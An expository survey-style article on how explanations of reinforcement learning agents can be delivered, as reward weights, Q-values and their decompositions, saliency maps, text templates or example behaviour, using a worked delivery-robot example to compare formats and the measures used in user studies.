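# Explanation formats for learned agents: weights, saliency maps, text, and example behaviour

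## What an explanation of a learned agent contains and the forms it can take

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts itself to score more in future. Researchers have used the method for video games, robots, traffic lights and heating systems. Training usually produces a neural network, and nobody can work out the agent's plan by reading the numbers inside it. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make an agent's behaviour understandable to the people who build it, work alongside it or have to decide whether to rely on it.

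An explanation can reach those people as numbers, a picture with some regions highlighted, a sentence, or a few recordings of the agent at work. It is hard to tell which form works best for which purpose, because experimenters who change the form of an explanation usually change its content as well. A better result could come from either change. Explaining why form and content tend to change together requires some vocabulary and a small worked example.

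### The basic terms, and a delivery robot

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, as far as the agent can detect it, such as a robot's position and the floor plan, or the pixels on a game screen. An action is one of the moves available in that state. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, a single number that can be positive or negative. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It can always pick the same action in a given state, or it can assign probabilities to several. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions the agent took in them.

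An agent receives rewards one step at a time, but a good decision often reduces reward now and increases it later. The quantity to look at is therefore the Q-value, the expected total future reward if an agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as Q^π(s, a), for action a in state s under policy π. Many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that distant ones count for less.

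The reward has to come from somewhere, and a common simplification makes it linear:

R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state, and w is a list of reward weights, which set how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. R(s) is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which designers supply the features in advance and the robot learns the weights. The paper's own method does not assume predefined features, because people would then have to devise new ones by hand for every task. Reward weights can explain an agent to a user only if someone has written the reward in terms of features the user recognises, and an agent trained on raw pixels and a game score may have no such features.

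Suppose a delivery robot's reward does have this form. The robot gets +20 for delivering its parcel, −1 for every step and −3 for every mud cell it enters, with no discounting. Two routes lead from its starting cell to the door. The short route has 4 steps and one mud cell, so the Q-value of setting off on it is 20 − 4 − 3 = 13. The detour has 6 steps and no mud, so the Q-value of setting off on it is 20 − 6 = 14. The robot therefore takes the detour, whose two extra steps subtract 2 from its total reward, whereas the mud cell would subtract 3.

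### What a person may want explained

A question about a learned agent can concern one action ("Why did it turn left at the start?"), a whole run ("Why did the three o'clock delivery take so long?"), or the policy ("How does it treat mud?"). A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the policy as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) takes these terms from supervised learning, where a model labels one item at a time. Supervised learning has no counterpart to a run of connected decisions, which may be why neither term clearly covers explanations of a run.

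People may care whether an explanation addresses a single action or the agent's strategy, whatever form it takes. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) reports a small study in which 82 participants compared pairs of explanations, picked the more helpful one in each pair, and then said which properties had guided them. They preferred explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave ample information. The test case was so simple that the best single action was mostly obvious, so an explanation of one action may have seemed pointless. The participants' preferences also don't show that these explanations helped them understand the agent better.

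Once the target is settled, the explainer still has to choose what information to give. An explanation of the robot's turn at the start could give the feature that the decision depended on (the mud), the values of the two routes (14 against 13), the expected future (at the door in six steps, wheels clean), or past behaviour (the robot went round the mud on its last ten runs). Each of these gives the reader different information. For example, someone told only that the mud mattered would not know by how much, and watching ten detours would not tell them whether the robot would drive through the mud if the way round took nine steps. It would, because the detour would then be worth only 11, against 13 for driving through the mud.

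### Four formats

An explanation's format is the form in which it presents information. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) uses "modality" in much the same sense, to mean the medium of delivery, and distinguishes it from interactivity, which is whether users can do anything with an explanation besides look at it.

A numerical explanation shows reward weights, Q-values or a reward decomposition. A reward decomposition splits a Q-value into one part for each kind of reward and usually appears as bars. A saliency map is an image of the agent's input that highlights the regions that most affect its output. One way to find these regions is to blur or mask parts of the image and see how the output changes. Text explanations often come from a template, a fixed sentence pattern whose blanks the system fills from the agent's model, values or behaviour. Some systems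 compose sentences freely instead. Example behaviour can be shown as full trajectories or as a policy summary, which is a small set of states or short trajectories chosen to represent how the agent behaves.

The robot's choice looks like this in each.

| Format | The choice at the starting cell |
|---|---|
| Numbers | Detour 14, short route 13. |
| Saliency map | A plan of the floor, pale everywhere except the mud cell on the short route, which is bright red. |
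| Text template | "The robot took the *detour* because the *short route* crosses *1* mud cell." |
| Example behaviour | A six-step clip of the robot going round the mud to the door. |

All four lines are true of the same decision, but they contain different information. The figures give the margin without the reason for it. The map shows that the mud cell mattered, because masking it would raise the short route's value from 13 to 16, but doesn't show whether mud raises or lowers the value. The map would highlight the same cell for a robot with a weight of +3 for mud, since masking it would also shift the value by 3 points. The sentence gives the reason and its direction, but leaves out how close the choice was. The clip shows everything the robot did, without the alternatives it rejected. A viewer who knows the floor plan and assumes the robot chose the better route can work out that one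 mud cell carries a larger penalty than two steps, but can't tell whether that penalty is 3 or 300.

If an experimenter gave each row of the table to a different group of people, the group given the sentence might best predict what the robot would do on a new floor. That would not show that sentences are the best format, because the rows also differ in content. The content of the first row could also be written as a sentence, "The detour is worth 14 and the short route 13", or drawn as two bars of different heights. It could also be shown on a floor plan with each route coloured by its value. The plan would look much like a saliency map, but its colours would represent expected reward rather than influence on the output.

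### Attempts to hold the information fixed

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, make a similar distinction for linear rewards. "Feature space" explanations list features and weights, while "policy space" explanations work through the agent's actions. They hold that both kinds aim to convey the features, the weights and what these mean for action. They class reward decomposition as a policy-space explanation because it attaches to particular actions, although the user sees numbers. A full list of weights is the most direct and complete option, but a person may be unable to keep many features in mind at once or to turn the weights into a plan. Sanneman and Shah therefore expected lists to do better in simple settings and demonstrations in complex ones, and proposed an experiment to test this. Explanations with the same aim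 can still differ in content. The delivery robot's list of weights gives the exact penalty for mud, whereas the clip shows only a minimum for that penalty.

Some experiments vary the content and the form of an explanation at the same time. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied saliency maps and reward-decomposition bars in a simple strategy game with 124 participants. The maps showed what the agent attended to, and the bars showed its predictions of future rewards by type. Any difference between people who saw only maps and people who saw only bars could come from the form of the explanation or from its content, since one group learned about attention and the other about reward.

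*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim and Riedl, 2022) partly separates the effect of format from that of content. Two groups saw the same broad kind of information, about reward, one as a heatmap and the other as Q-values. A third group saw "experiential" explanations, which covered objects in the environment as well as reward. The researchers then checked whether participants used the kinds of information they had received when they wrote their own reasons. The share that did was 21% for the heatmap, 28% for the Q-values and 71% for the experiential explanations. People in the first two groups mostly relied on what they had already seen the agent do, so the reward information got little use in either format. The much higher share in the third group is weak evidence about format alone, because the content also changed.

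The study that most closely matches content across formats comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in Bayesian optimisation, a method of searching for good settings when the formula linking settings to results is unknown. The 213 online participants tuned a virtual egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg, with five attempts at each of six tasks. The system recommended settings and, in the explained condition, also advised which to adjust, using a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence. Having any explanation raised the success rate, reduced the number of attempts and improved comprehension, without increasing reported task load. The three formats had similar effects.

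That is decent evidence that format can matter less than people assume, at least for a short task with a handful of settings. The test is not quite clean, though, because the bars and the rules carried different information. The bars could show by their length how much a change was likely to hurt, something rules convey poorly, while the rules gave numerical ranges for the settings worth adjusting. The sentences did match the rules, since the researchers had a language model write them from the same output using a fixed template.

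Taschdjian (2020), in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, asked 120 people to imagine a laundry robot that had folded a shirt inside out, and to pick the best of three explanations, presented as text, icons or a chart. A third of the participants chose among contrastive explanations (the other shirts have a label inside the collar and this one doesn't), a third among causal ones and a third among examples. Text was the most popular choice in every group, with 25, 16 and 21 choices respectively, and its lead was widest for the contrastive explanations, where the chart got 4. These numbers are small and measure only preference. A more lasting limitation, which Taschdjian concedes, is that perfect parity between the modes is probably impossible. Sentences can be worded and charts drawn in many ways, and an experiment tests only the versions it uses.

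### How surveys sort explanations

The survey literature has not separated what an explanation contains from the form it takes, and survey authors do not agree on a classification scheme. Saulières, who drew on 12 earlier surveys and reviewed more than 250 papers, gives several examples. Puiutta and Veith sort by scope (local or global) and by whether the policy is readable in itself or needs explaining after training. Dazeley and colleagues separate explanations of what the agent perceives from explanations of what it does. Milani and colleagues use three groups: the features behind a single action, the training experiences or parts of the problem that led to the behaviour, and long-term behaviour.

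The groups also overlap. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a policy written as a readable program, which one scheme classifies under feature importance, explains the agent's long-term goals just as well. It adds that schemes borrowed from general explainable AI overlook components specific to reinforcement learning, such as reward and policy.

Saulières's survey classifies each method by what it explains and how. The survey covers 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a particular run. Half of the works on policies (88) use a readable form of policy such as a decision tree, either learned that way or fitted afterwards as a stand-in for the network. Another 29 produce policy summaries. Among the works on single actions, 32 use saliency maps and 10 explain the choice by its expected reward, 8 of them through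 reward decomposition. The survey appeared in October 2026, but its search stopped at 2024, so these figures omit newer work.

This scheme has no separate heading for text. It puts template systems under the probability of reaching a state, and groups a system that produces a sentence alongside an attention map with the saliency maps. That is reasonable for a classification based on targets and methods, but it doesn't show how much work has used text. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) sorts methods from explainable AI in general by output, under numeric, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed headings. It has no heading for recordings of behaviour, which is understandable because most of the models it covers produce one prediction at a time and have no behaviour to record.

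Experiments with people are scarce, whatever the scheme. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed, and four years later Saulières found them in 55 of 238. Both shares are a little under a quarter.

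## How to test whether a person can use an explanation

Experiments with people are scarce across explainable AI, not only in reinforcement learning. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) reports that Nauta and colleagues found user studies in only 22% of 312 papers on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites a similar figure, 21%, for methods that produce contrastive explanations. The field study also cites a survey by Peters and colleagues in which 110 of 126 quantitative user studies targeted lay users and only 6 targeted technology or domain experts. Lay participants are a poor match for studies of debugging explanations, whose users are mostly developers.

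The choice of task matters too, because participants can find an explanation clear and still be wrong about what the agent will do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call for tests of "actionability", an explanation's ability to change what people do. They describe several such tests and illustrate them in an invented grid world where a soldier guards farmers from skeletons, but report no experiment of their own.

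### Tasks with a right answer

In action prediction, a person looks at a state and predicts what the agent will do. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) used this test with an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II. The test is simple to score and suits most environments, but its questions can be too easy. For example, once the delivery robot has turned into the detour, anyone can predict its next step. Gyevnar and Towers add that one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. The test also can't be used to evaluate explanations that state the next action, because they give away the answer.

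The choice of test states also matters, because participants who have watched a robot on one floor can answer questions about that floor from memory. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people watched a robot's demonstrations and then predicted its behaviour in new environments, which requires them to have learned something general about its policy.

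In a goal identification test, a person says which reward function an agent learned to maximise. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and picked that agent's goal from the four. The researchers know the right answer because they set the rewards. However, they have to train a separate agent for each goal, and the difficulty depends on which goals they include. Some goals also produce identical behaviour, as mud penalties of 3 and 300 do for the delivery robot.

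Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking the person what the agent is trying to achieve over its next few actions. This is useful for long tasks, but they know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the states by hand. Another of their tests is to ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For the delivery robot, right answers include removing the mud and lengthening the detour to eight steps.

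Researchers can also have participants study explanations of two agents and choose the better one. This resembles deciding which robot to buy or deploy, and researchers can check the answer by measuring each agent's reward. However, they have to tell participants what counts as good performance, and a participant may choose correctly just by noticing one glaring mistake by the worse agent. Another test is to have participants identify faulty agents. This is harder in one respect, because there may be no second agent for comparison. The study must also include sound agents, or a participant who called every agent faulty would get full marks.

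In a free-description test, people answer in their own words. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched StarCraft II agents with one of two types of explanation or with none, and then wrote their own explanations. The researchers sorted these 240 explanations by content. Free description can reveal ideas that no multiple-choice list would include, but sorting the answers requires judgement, and a short answer doesn't always mean poor understanding.

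### Scoring one misunderstanding in several ways

Sanneman and Shah propose turning free descriptions into a ranking of the agent's priorities. A coder notes which features the person mentions and which of each pair the person considers more important. Another option is to show people a list that includes irrelevant features and have them select and weight the ones that matter. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a simpler score based only on the pairs:

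feature ranking = |W_H ∩ W_R| / |W_H ∪ W_R|

W_H is the set of pairwise rankings the person gives, and W_R is the set that is true of the agent. The score is the number of rankings in both sets divided by the number of distinct rankings in either set.

Suppose a person swaps two of the delivery robot's weights and thinks the penalty is 3 for a step and 1 for a mud cell. The robot's true order of importance is delivery, mud, steps, which gives three pairwise rankings: delivery over mud, delivery over steps, and mud over steps. The person gets the first two right but puts steps over mud. The robot's rankings and the person's have two in common out of four distinct rankings, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Sanneman and Shah's original formula also counts the features themselves. All three match, which raises the score to 5/7, or about 0.71.

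To score what people would do with their understanding, Sanneman and Shah have them demonstrate the behaviour they think is best for the agent. The measure depends on regret, which is the reward lost by following that demonstration instead of the best one:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*)

Here ξ* is the best trajectory, ξ_H is the person's, and R gives the true total reward of each. The person with the swapped weights values the short route at 20 − 12 − 1 = 7 and the detour at 20 − 18 = 2, so they choose the short route. The true value of the short route is 13 and that of the detour is 14, so the score is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93.

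In 2023, Sanneman and colleagues changed the denominator to the difference between the best and worst possible rewards. If the two routes are the only options, the worst reward is 13, so the denominator is 1 and the score drops to 0. If the robot could also spend ten steps in mud without delivering anything, the worst reward would be −40 and the same mistake would score 0.98.

The table shows how the person with the swapped weights scores on each measure when there are only two routes. The last column gives the average score for picking a route, or an order for the three features, at random.

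| Measure | Swapped weights | Random guessing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Action prediction at the starting cell | 0 | 0.50 |
| Feature ranking, pairs only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Feature ranking, features and pairs | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Best demonstration, divided by best reward | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Best demonstration, divided by best minus worst | 0 | 0.50 |

So a person who scores 0.93 for "understanding" can do worse than guessing. The measures can also disagree in the other direction. Someone who thinks the penalty for a mud cell equals the penalty for one and a half steps would rank all three features correctly and score 1. They would still wrongly predict the short route, because the robot takes the detour only if the penalty for mud is greater than that for two steps. A person who thought the robot gained 3 for every mud cell would also score 1, because the ranking ignores whether weights are positive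 or negative.

Tests of understanding can also disagree when the participants are real people. Sanneman and colleagues showed people simplified reward functions as heat maps that grouped places or colours together. The less accurately the groups reflected the true rewards, the worse people did at feature ranking, both in a navigation task and in a task about collecting coloured samples. Their best-demonstration scores followed the same pattern in the navigation task but not in the colour task, where the heat maps were more complicated. Sanneman and Shah had earlier suggested adding the scores from such tests into a composite measure. A composite would hide this kind of disagreement, so researchers who use one should also report the separate scores.

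### Ratings and workload

Self-reports are easier to collect. After its prediction tasks, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* had participants rate the explanations on seven qualities, including understandability, satisfaction, usefulness and trust. A satisfaction rating shows whether people liked an explanation, and a rating of understanding shows how well they think they understood it. Trust ratings measure their willingness to rely on the agent, while confidence ratings usually apply to a particular answer. None of these ratings can replace a test of accuracy, and Towers and colleagues found that ratings of understanding did not correspond to accuracy.

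Trust ratings are especially hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Milani and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may increase trust even if it has no basis in the agent's actual decision process. They use "fidelity" for what other researchers call faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what produced the behaviour. A person can understand an unfaithful explanation perfectly and make bad predictions because of it. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, partly because people may not adopt explanations they dislike.

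Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, six questions that people answer after a task. Sanneman and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that explanations had no consistent effect on workload. Some studies reported lower workload because people got critical information more easily, some reported higher workload because people had more to process, and others found little difference.

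An overall workload score can also combine different demands. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), people and a robot shared control of position and force in a physical task. Median physical demand was 66.5 out of 100 when the person controlled both and 3 when the robot did, but mental demand did not differ significantly. The same problem may affect studies of explanations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot told people which features of its reward it was uncertain about, and they moved its arm by hand to demonstrate the right behaviour. The explanations led to a better learned reward but did not reduce workload. The paper attributes this to the physical work, since participants guided the same robot through the same motion equally often with or without an explanation. The demonstrations also varied more on the features the robot had not mentioned, which suggests that people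 paid less attention to those features.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend recording how long people take to answer as a rough measure of mental effort, though they acknowledge that it is very noisy.

### Baselines and confidence

A study needs a group that sees no explanation, to separate what people learned from what they already assumed. Suppose 90% of people who read an explanation of the delivery robot correctly predict the detour. That is weak evidence that the explanation helped if 88% of people without one also predict the detour because they expect robots to avoid mud.

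Studies differ in what they show the baseline group. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, the group saw the correct answer with no further explanation, while in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* the group saw a visual description of the agent's behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could also serve as a baseline. To do better than this description, an explanation has to provide more than the action itself.

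A study should also compare each group's score with the score expected from guessing. If both groups in a four-goal test are right 25% of the time, neither has learned anything useful. Even a score above chance on one goal may be misleading if people favour a particular answer. When Towers and colleagues gave participants a sentence describing the agent's next action, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was the right answer for only 100 of them. Choosing "survive" too often raises accuracy for that goal and lowers it for the others, so a study should report which answers people chose as well as how often they were right.

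Confidence matters because people act on answers they feel sure of. If two people each get 60% of the answers right, the one who is unsure about the other 40% can ask for help or watch the agent for longer, while the one who is sure of every answer has no reason to. Gyevnar and Towers point out that firmly held false beliefs can leave people worse off than no explanation would. Towers and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every answer, which let them compare accuracy at each level of confidence.

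### What an explanation is worth for a decision

None of these tests shows how much improvement was possible. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) addresses this by starting with a decision, for which the researcher specifies the available actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, the probability of each possible value of that fact, and a score for each action under each value. The upper limit on performance is the score that an ideal decision-maker would get by knowing exactly how the evidence relates to the unknown fact.

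Suppose half of a batch of delivery robots ignore mud. An inspector reads each robot's log and accepts or rejects the robot, scoring 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who ignored the logs could average no more than 0.5. Suppose an ideal reader would average 0.9. Guo and colleagues call the difference, 0.4, the theoretic value of explanation. It depends on the decision problem, not on any particular explanation. If it were close to zero, we would have little reason to expect any explanation to help.

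The human-complementary value is the part of an explanation's potential benefit that people do not already achieve without it. To find it, the researcher collects inspectors' decisions without an explanation and calculates the score an ideal decision-maker could get from those decisions alone. If inspectors are right 70% of the time about both sound and faulty robots, that score is 0.7, which leaves a human-complementary value of 0.2. The behavioural value is the change in people's performance when they receive the explanation, measured in a randomised experiment. If their score rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the behavioural value is 0.05, a quarter of the available improvement. The behavioural value can be negative if the explanation misleads people.

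Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Explanations help people only because people miss some of the information in the evidence. Format must matter for the same reason, since an ideal reader would do equally well with a sentence or a chart that contained the same information.

The framework also offers a way to check whether two formats contain the same information for a given decision. Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the explanation alone. If a sentence and a chart differ on this measure, a difference in people's performance may come from content. In their example of deciding whether to perform a biopsy, a similar past case helped an ideal decision-maker more than feature-importance scores did.

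They then reanalysed two experiments in which people classified text with help from an AI. When people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples raised it by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Most of the real heatmaps' benefit therefore did not depend on which words they marked, which a comparison against no explanation alone would not have shown. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. The explanations there contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured.

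In a test similar to the search for a faulty agent, Guo and colleagues trained one language classifier on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A judge saw between one and five of a model's internal features and had to say which data the model was trained on. Three features contained nearly all the information available for the decision, but they improved the judge's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five improved it by 4. The judge was another language model standing in for a person, so it is unknown whether human auditors would leave as much of the information unused.

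## Numerical weights and values

A person may have all the numbers they need to predict an agent's behaviour but still have to calculate the prediction. The amount of calculation depends on which numbers they get. Reward weights concern the whole policy, whereas a Q-value concerns one action in one state. Researchers also split Q-values into parts, either by type of reward or by the time step at which the agent expects each reward. The table gives all four kinds of number for the delivery robot, with the mud on the second cell of the short route.

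| Kind of number | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | +20 per delivery, −1 per step, −3 per mud cell | the same |
| Q-value | 13 | 14 |
| Q-value by type of reward | delivery 20, steps −4, mud −3 | delivery 20, steps −6, mud 0 |
| Q-value by time step | −1, −4, −1, +19 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +19 |

### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

Reward decomposition works whenever the reward is a sum of separate types. If c stands for a type, such as steps or mud, then

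R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Write γ for the discount factor and t for the number of steps from now. Substituting this sum into the definition of the Q-value gives

Q(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_c R_c(s_t, a_t)] = Σ_c E[Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t, a_t)] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so we can add up each type of reward over time and then combine the types. Each Q_c is the agent's expected total reward of type c.

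All the parts have to be calculated for the same policy. Suppose the robot could still turn back just before the mud, and the part for mud was calculated as if the robot would always do whatever avoids mud. That part would then be 0 instead of −3 for setting off on the short route, and the parts would add up to 20 − 4 + 0 = 16, more than either route earns.

When the reward is linear, each part of the decomposed value is a feature's weight multiplied by the amount of that feature the agent expects to encounter. The −6 for steps on the detour is a weight of −1 times six steps. Decomposition therefore spares readers the planning they would have to do if given just the weights, but only for the state and actions shown.

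*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, a poster by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, gives the example of a program that chooses whether to move up, down, left or right. Its total reward is the reward from each fruit plus a penalty for lightning, and it learns a separate Q-function for each type of reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends this approach to actor-critic methods, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates their value. It is meant for designers trying to find out why training has failed. If the delivery robot's mud part were 0 for a route that plainly crosses mud, its designer would know to check that part.

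To explain a choice between two actions, we can subtract one set of parts from the other. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula for this "reward difference explanation", in which the arrow marks a list of parts:

Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q⃗(s, a₁) − Q⃗(s, a₂)

Compared with the short route, the detour scores the same on delivery, 2 lower on steps and 3 higher on mud, so its total score is 1 higher.

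These differences depend on how the designer divided the reward. If the designer had put steps and mud into a single type called "travel cost", the parts would be −7 for the short route and −6 for the detour. The robot would behave the same way, but the explanation would no longer show that the robot accepts extra steps to avoid mud. Even well-chosen types may not help people understand an agent. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, reward bars clearly improved understanding only when combined with saliency maps.

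### Minimal sufficient explanations

A reward with a dozen types produces a dozen differences, many of them small. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, introduced a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages of the chosen action. In symbols, it is the smallest set M of types with positive differences for which

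Σ_(c in M) Δ_c > total of the disadvantages

In the original example, mud is the only advantage, and its 3 points outweigh the 2 lost on steps. The method can leave more out of an explanation when there are more types of reward. Suppose the robot also loses reward for passing close to people, climbing ramps and using its battery. Compared with the short route, the detour now gains 3 on mud, 2 on people and 1 on ramps, and loses 2 on steps and 0.5 on battery. The gain on mud alone outweighs the total loss of 2.5, so the explanation leaves out people and ramps.

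The robot would still take the detour if someone cleaned up the mud, because the detour would gain 3 on people and ramps and lose only 2.5. A reader told that the robot took the detour because of the mud might expect it to take the short route then. The explanation lists enough reasons to justify the choice but leaves out others that would also have been enough. Someone who wants to change the robot's behaviour needs the full set of differences.

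### Splitting a Q-value by time

A Q-value does not show when the agent expects to receive rewards. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) modify the agent's future reward estimator to predict the next N expected rewards instead of only their total, a method they call temporal reward decomposition.

The predictions add up to the Q-value only if the last one also includes all later rewards. With N = 4, the detour would appear as −1, −1, −1 and +17, and the reader would not see that the robot takes two more steps before it delivers the parcel.

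The sequence of expected rewards for the short route, −1, −4, −1, +19, shows that the robot expects something bad on its second step, but not what it is. An observer can check this prediction long before the delivery ends. If the robot reaches the second cell and receives −1, the prediction was wrong. The numbers are also averages over possible outcomes, so an expected reward of 10 could mean a certain reward of 10 or an even chance of 20 or 0.

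An agent could in principle split its expected reward by both type and time. With three reward types and six time steps, each action would have 18 numbers. A reader could use them to answer most questions about the choice, but would need some time to read them.

### Are the weights the complete explanation?

There is a good argument for showing people only the weights. In a known environment with a known discount factor, the weights determine the Q-value of every action under the best policy, so anyone who has them could work out those values, even for floors the robot has never visited.

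The exact values matter, though. If the mud penalty were 1.5 instead of 3, the features would keep their order of importance, but the robot would drive through the mud, because the short route would be worth 14.5 and the detour only 14.

A large weight doesn't always affect a choice. Delivery has by far the largest weight, but it doesn't affect the choice of route because both routes end in a delivery. A weight shows how much the reward changes when a feature changes, so a reader also needs to know which features differ between the options.

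Even the ranking of the weights depends on the units. If the designer had measured mud in tenths of a cell, its weight would be −0.3 per unit, and mud would rank below steps. The robot would still lose 3 points for a full cell of mud, so it would behave as before. A ranking of weights therefore means little unless the features have comparable scales.

Exact weights avoid the problem of ranking, but the reader still has to work out which plan they favour. Comparing two routes takes two short sums. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, however, a robot that moves only right or down has 48,620 routes from one corner to the opposite one. A computer can compare them quickly, but a supervisor with a list of weights has to rely on judgement.

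Some evidence suggests that knowing a reward is partly separate from knowing the behaviour it leads to. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four measures of how well a person's reward function matches an agent's and collected data on them from human participants. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that vary together, produced two components, one concerning features and weights and the other concerning the policies that follow from them.

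The weights also describe what training rewarded, which the agent may not have learned to pursue well. If the delivery robot had met no mud during training, −3 would still be the correct weight but might play no part in its decisions. By contrast, an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value acts on those values, so they are faithful to its choice even when they are inaccurate predictions of what will happen.

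Weights also don't help when the features have no names, which Sanneman and Shah point out can happen inside a deep network. A reader couldn't interpret a weight of −0.7 on internal quantity 41, for example. Reward decomposition can still help with such an agent if its designers built the reward from named types, but an agent that learned its reward as one opaque number has no ready-made types to show.

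### How well people use weights

Sanneman and Shah had predicted that lists of weights would work best for simple rewards and demonstrations for complex ones. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanation types, using rewards with different numbers of features. When rewards had more features, people had a higher workload and understood them less well. Giving people direct information about the reward was still effective at every level of complexity, which counts against the idea that lists stop working once there are many features. Full or nearly full information was also associated with higher workload.

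Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. For the delivery robot, an abstraction might replace separate weights for mud, gravel and wet leaves with one weight for "dirty ground". When the reward was complex, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

The success of direct information is less surprising if the test asks about features and weights, because a list of weights contains the answers. Success at predicting the agent's behaviour would be more impressive. The abstractions also contained less information than the full list, so the difference in workload could come from the amount of information rather than its form.

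In her thesis, Sanneman reports a wider series of experiments that also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents carried out the work. The results suggest the same trade-off between complete reward information and workload. Abstractions again looked promising, but only if they suited the setting and the user. Grouping mud with gravel may help someone predict the robot's route, but it won't help a cleaner decide which of the two to remove. Participants also gave better ratings when there were more agents. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones.

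### Simplifying a reward automatically

People designed those abstractions by hand. Sanneman and colleagues generated theirs with the information bottleneck, a method of compressing data while keeping what is useful for a prediction. In their version, X stands for the features, Y for the reward and Z for the group into which the explanation puts X. The method looks for groups that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

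I(Y; Z), the informativeness of the groups, is the number of bits of information they preserve about the reward. I(X; Z), their complexity, is the number of bits they preserve about the features. β sets the penalty on complexity, so a larger β leads to fewer and coarser groups. The researchers also measured distortion, the mean squared error of the best possible guess at the reward from the group alone.

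Suppose the delivery robot crosses four surfaces equally often, with rewards of 0 for tile, −1 for carpet, −3 for mud and −4 for gravel. The table compares some ways of grouping the surfaces.

| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four together | 0 | 2.5 |
| Tile with carpet, mud with gravel | 1 | 0.25 |
| Tile with mud, carpet with gravel | 1 | 2.25 |
| All four separate | 2 | 0 |

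Both ways of making two groups have the same complexity, but one has nine times the distortion of the other. The researchers used this to vary distortion separately from complexity. They based some groups on the true reward and others on something else, such as a square's horizontal position, which divided a grid into vertical strips.

In one task, people planned a path across a 5-by-5 grid of squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1. The rewards either fell steadily with distance from the best square or were random. In the other task, people planned a path that collected coloured samples. A sample's value depended on how blue it was, either rising smoothly with blueness or taking one of eight set levels. Heat maps divided the squares or colours into one to eight groups. The analysis included 45 people in each task, and each person saw two reward functions.

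The next table gives the correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. An asterisk marks results with p < 0.001, and the other results were not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

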